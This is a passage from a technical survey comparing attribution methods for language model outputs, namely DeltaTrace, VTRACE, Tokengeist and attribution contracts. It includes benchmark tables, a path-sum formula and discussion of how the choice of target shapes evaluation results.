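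*DeltaTrace* compares attribution methods on the 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace, using Qwen3-8B for all of them. The results below use RISE, which removes input tokens in order of score and averages the model's support for the stored response as it does so, so lower values are better.

| Task | AttnLRP | IFR | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 8 keys in a long text | 0.377 | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
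| Following a variable through 10 assignments | 0.357 | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| HotpotQA | 0.155 | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH | 0.368 | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.286 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

The difference between IFR and FlashTrace shows roughly what FlashTrace's further steps add. They more than halve the value on HotpotQA but change it by about 1 percent on MATH, where one would expect the reasoning to matter most. On a related measure that also accounts for the size of the scores, FlashTrace did worse than IFR on 6 of the 10 synthetic retrieval and tracking tasks.

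DeltaTrace runs the model once on the original input and once with end-of-sequence tokens in place of all the sources, then goes backward through the network once rather than tracing in steps. In the backward pass, it uses the slope of the line between the two runs instead of the gradient's slope at the original input, so the scores add up to the measured fall in the log-probability of the response. DeltaTrace had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 10 of the 13 tasks.

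The choice of target may explain much of this. The test measures support for the whole stored response, including the reasoning, and DeltaTrace divides this same quantity among the tokens. FlashTrace starts from the final answer. A token that shaped a long digression in the reasoning but not the answer therefore counts in the test, even though a low score is correct for FlashTrace's target.

### Summing over all paths

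VTRACE, by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, replaces the limited number of steps with a sum over every path. It was built for models that read images as well as text. From one forward pass it computes a matrix W of direct contributions between all pairs of tokens, divided by the largest entry. The total influence is

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)^(−1) − I

where W² holds the paths with one token in between, W³ those with two, and so on, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the weight of longer paths. If B has a direct weight of 0.02 on the 1,360-euro sentence, and the path through the 680-euro sentence has weights of 0.5 and 0.9, then with γ = 1 the total is 0.02 + 0.45 = 0.47.

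Because the matrix covers all pairs, explaining more targets takes almost no extra time. Explaining one span took 0.24 seconds, and explaining all the generated tokens took 0.26 seconds. At about 3,000 tokens, the method used 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP. But the matrix grows with the square of the length, and at 100,000 tokens the matrix alone would take 40 GB with 32-bit numbers.

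Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE with Qwen3-VL-8B on six visual reasoning benchmarks, again attributing complete responses. They restored image and text tokens in order of score and measured how quickly the original response became probable again. Removing the indirect paths from VTRACE lowered the result from 0.610 to 0.470. This drop probably overstates the benefit of tracing those paths, because IFR, which uses only direct contributions, averaged about 0.54 on the same benchmarks. VTRACE improved on the best competing methods by 7.1 percent when restoring tokens and by 18 percent when removing them.

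The sum over paths may behave badly on much longer traces. If every pair of tokens had the same small weight w (including the factor γ), the first of T tokens would have a total influence on the last of

w(1 + w)^(T − 2)

For w = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, this is about 20,000 times the direct weight. Real weights are far from equal, but the calculation shows that many weak paths together can outweigh a strong direct one, and that a γ suited to one length may not work at another.

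### Conversations with tools

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces whole turns of a conversation. In one example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will give a full refund. One-step attribution ranks the preceding turn first, but that turn is a booking-system message that confirms the cancellation and contains nothing about insurance. The claim comes from an earlier decision in which the assistant combined the customer's health reason with an insurance entry in a database result.

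Tokengeist scores all the earlier turns with an existing attribution method and keeps the top three. It stops at user turns, follows a tool's result back to the request that produced it, and repeats the scoring for assistant turns, up to a depth of eight. It never adds the same turn twice, so the number of calls to the attribution method can't exceed the number of assistant turns. Without that rule, the number of calls could grow to 3^8, or 6,561. The conversations in the two test sets averaged 17 and 27 turns. With attention as the attribution method, each call is one forward pass.

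The results below are for TauBench, a set of simulated airline and retail conversations, with Llama-3.1-8B as the scoring model. Source recall is the percentage of original sources found. Edge F1 also measures whether the links between turns are correct.

| Base method | Edge F1, one step | Edge F1, traced | Source recall, one step | Source recall, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 20.3 | 52.5 | 18.6 | 89.1 |
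| AT2 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 21.0 | 88.0 |
| AttnTrace | 14.7 | 20.2 | 35.5 | 76.8 |
| Text similarity (no model internals) | 10.3 | 14.7 | 39.8 | 76.5 |

Even when the base scores measure only text similarity, tracing them back through the turns finds most of the sources. High source recall is therefore weak evidence that the base scores measure influence. The links between turns depend much more on the base method than source recall does.

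Language models made the reference graphs, which record where information came from, and humans checked some of them. A different model, GPT-4.1, wrote the TauBench conversations. The main test therefore measures corroborative attribution. When Llama-3.1-8B was used to explain conversations it had generated, tracing with averaged attention raised edge F1 from 32.1 to 58.7, but the score still measured agreement with an annotated graph, not the effect of removing a turn.

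### Stating the question before comparing

These methods explain different outputs and give credit to different text. Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with an "Attribution Contract" that specifies the number to be explained (such as a logit or log-probability), what stays fixed, the target output, how the model generates text, and which features can receive a score.

Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions with answers of up to 16 tokens, changing one setting at a time. When the model's own earlier tokens could receive credit, they received 29 percent of it and the question received 25 percent. Holding those tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the first, and only about half of the top five tokens were the same. Using the probability of the same token instead of its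 log-probability gave a correlation of 0.47. These rankings measure different things about the same model and text, so none of them is an error.

An attribution method can also hold decisions inside the model fixed. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many expert subnetworks. At 200 steps, integrated gradients left a median of 47 percent of the output change unexplained when the model chose its experts anew at each step, and 17 percent when it kept its original choice.

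For the methods in this section, the main differences are:

| Method | Target | What can receive credit | Computation | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 | One response sentence | Reasoning and context | Under half a pass, after training | Top-5 drop, LDS |
| AttriCoT | Every output step | All earlier units | S + T passes | Removing earlier units |
| FlashTrace | Final answer | Input, through the reasoning | About one pass per step | Removing input tokens |
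| DeltaTrace | Whole response | Selected prompt tokens | Two forward passes, one reverse | Removing input tokens |
| VTRACE | Any span, tested on whole responses | Image and prompt tokens | One pass, plus three to balance images and text | Removing and restoring input tokens |
| Tokengeist | One claim in a conversation | Earlier turns | One call per traced turn | Match with annotated graphs |

AT2 performed very differently in two of these tests. It found the text whose removal changes a response about as well as running many ablations did, but on TauBench, without tracing, it found only 21 percent of the original sources. The results differ because AT2's training ablations keep the earlier output in place, so it learned to predict direct influence, while most of the sources in TauBench lie several turns back.
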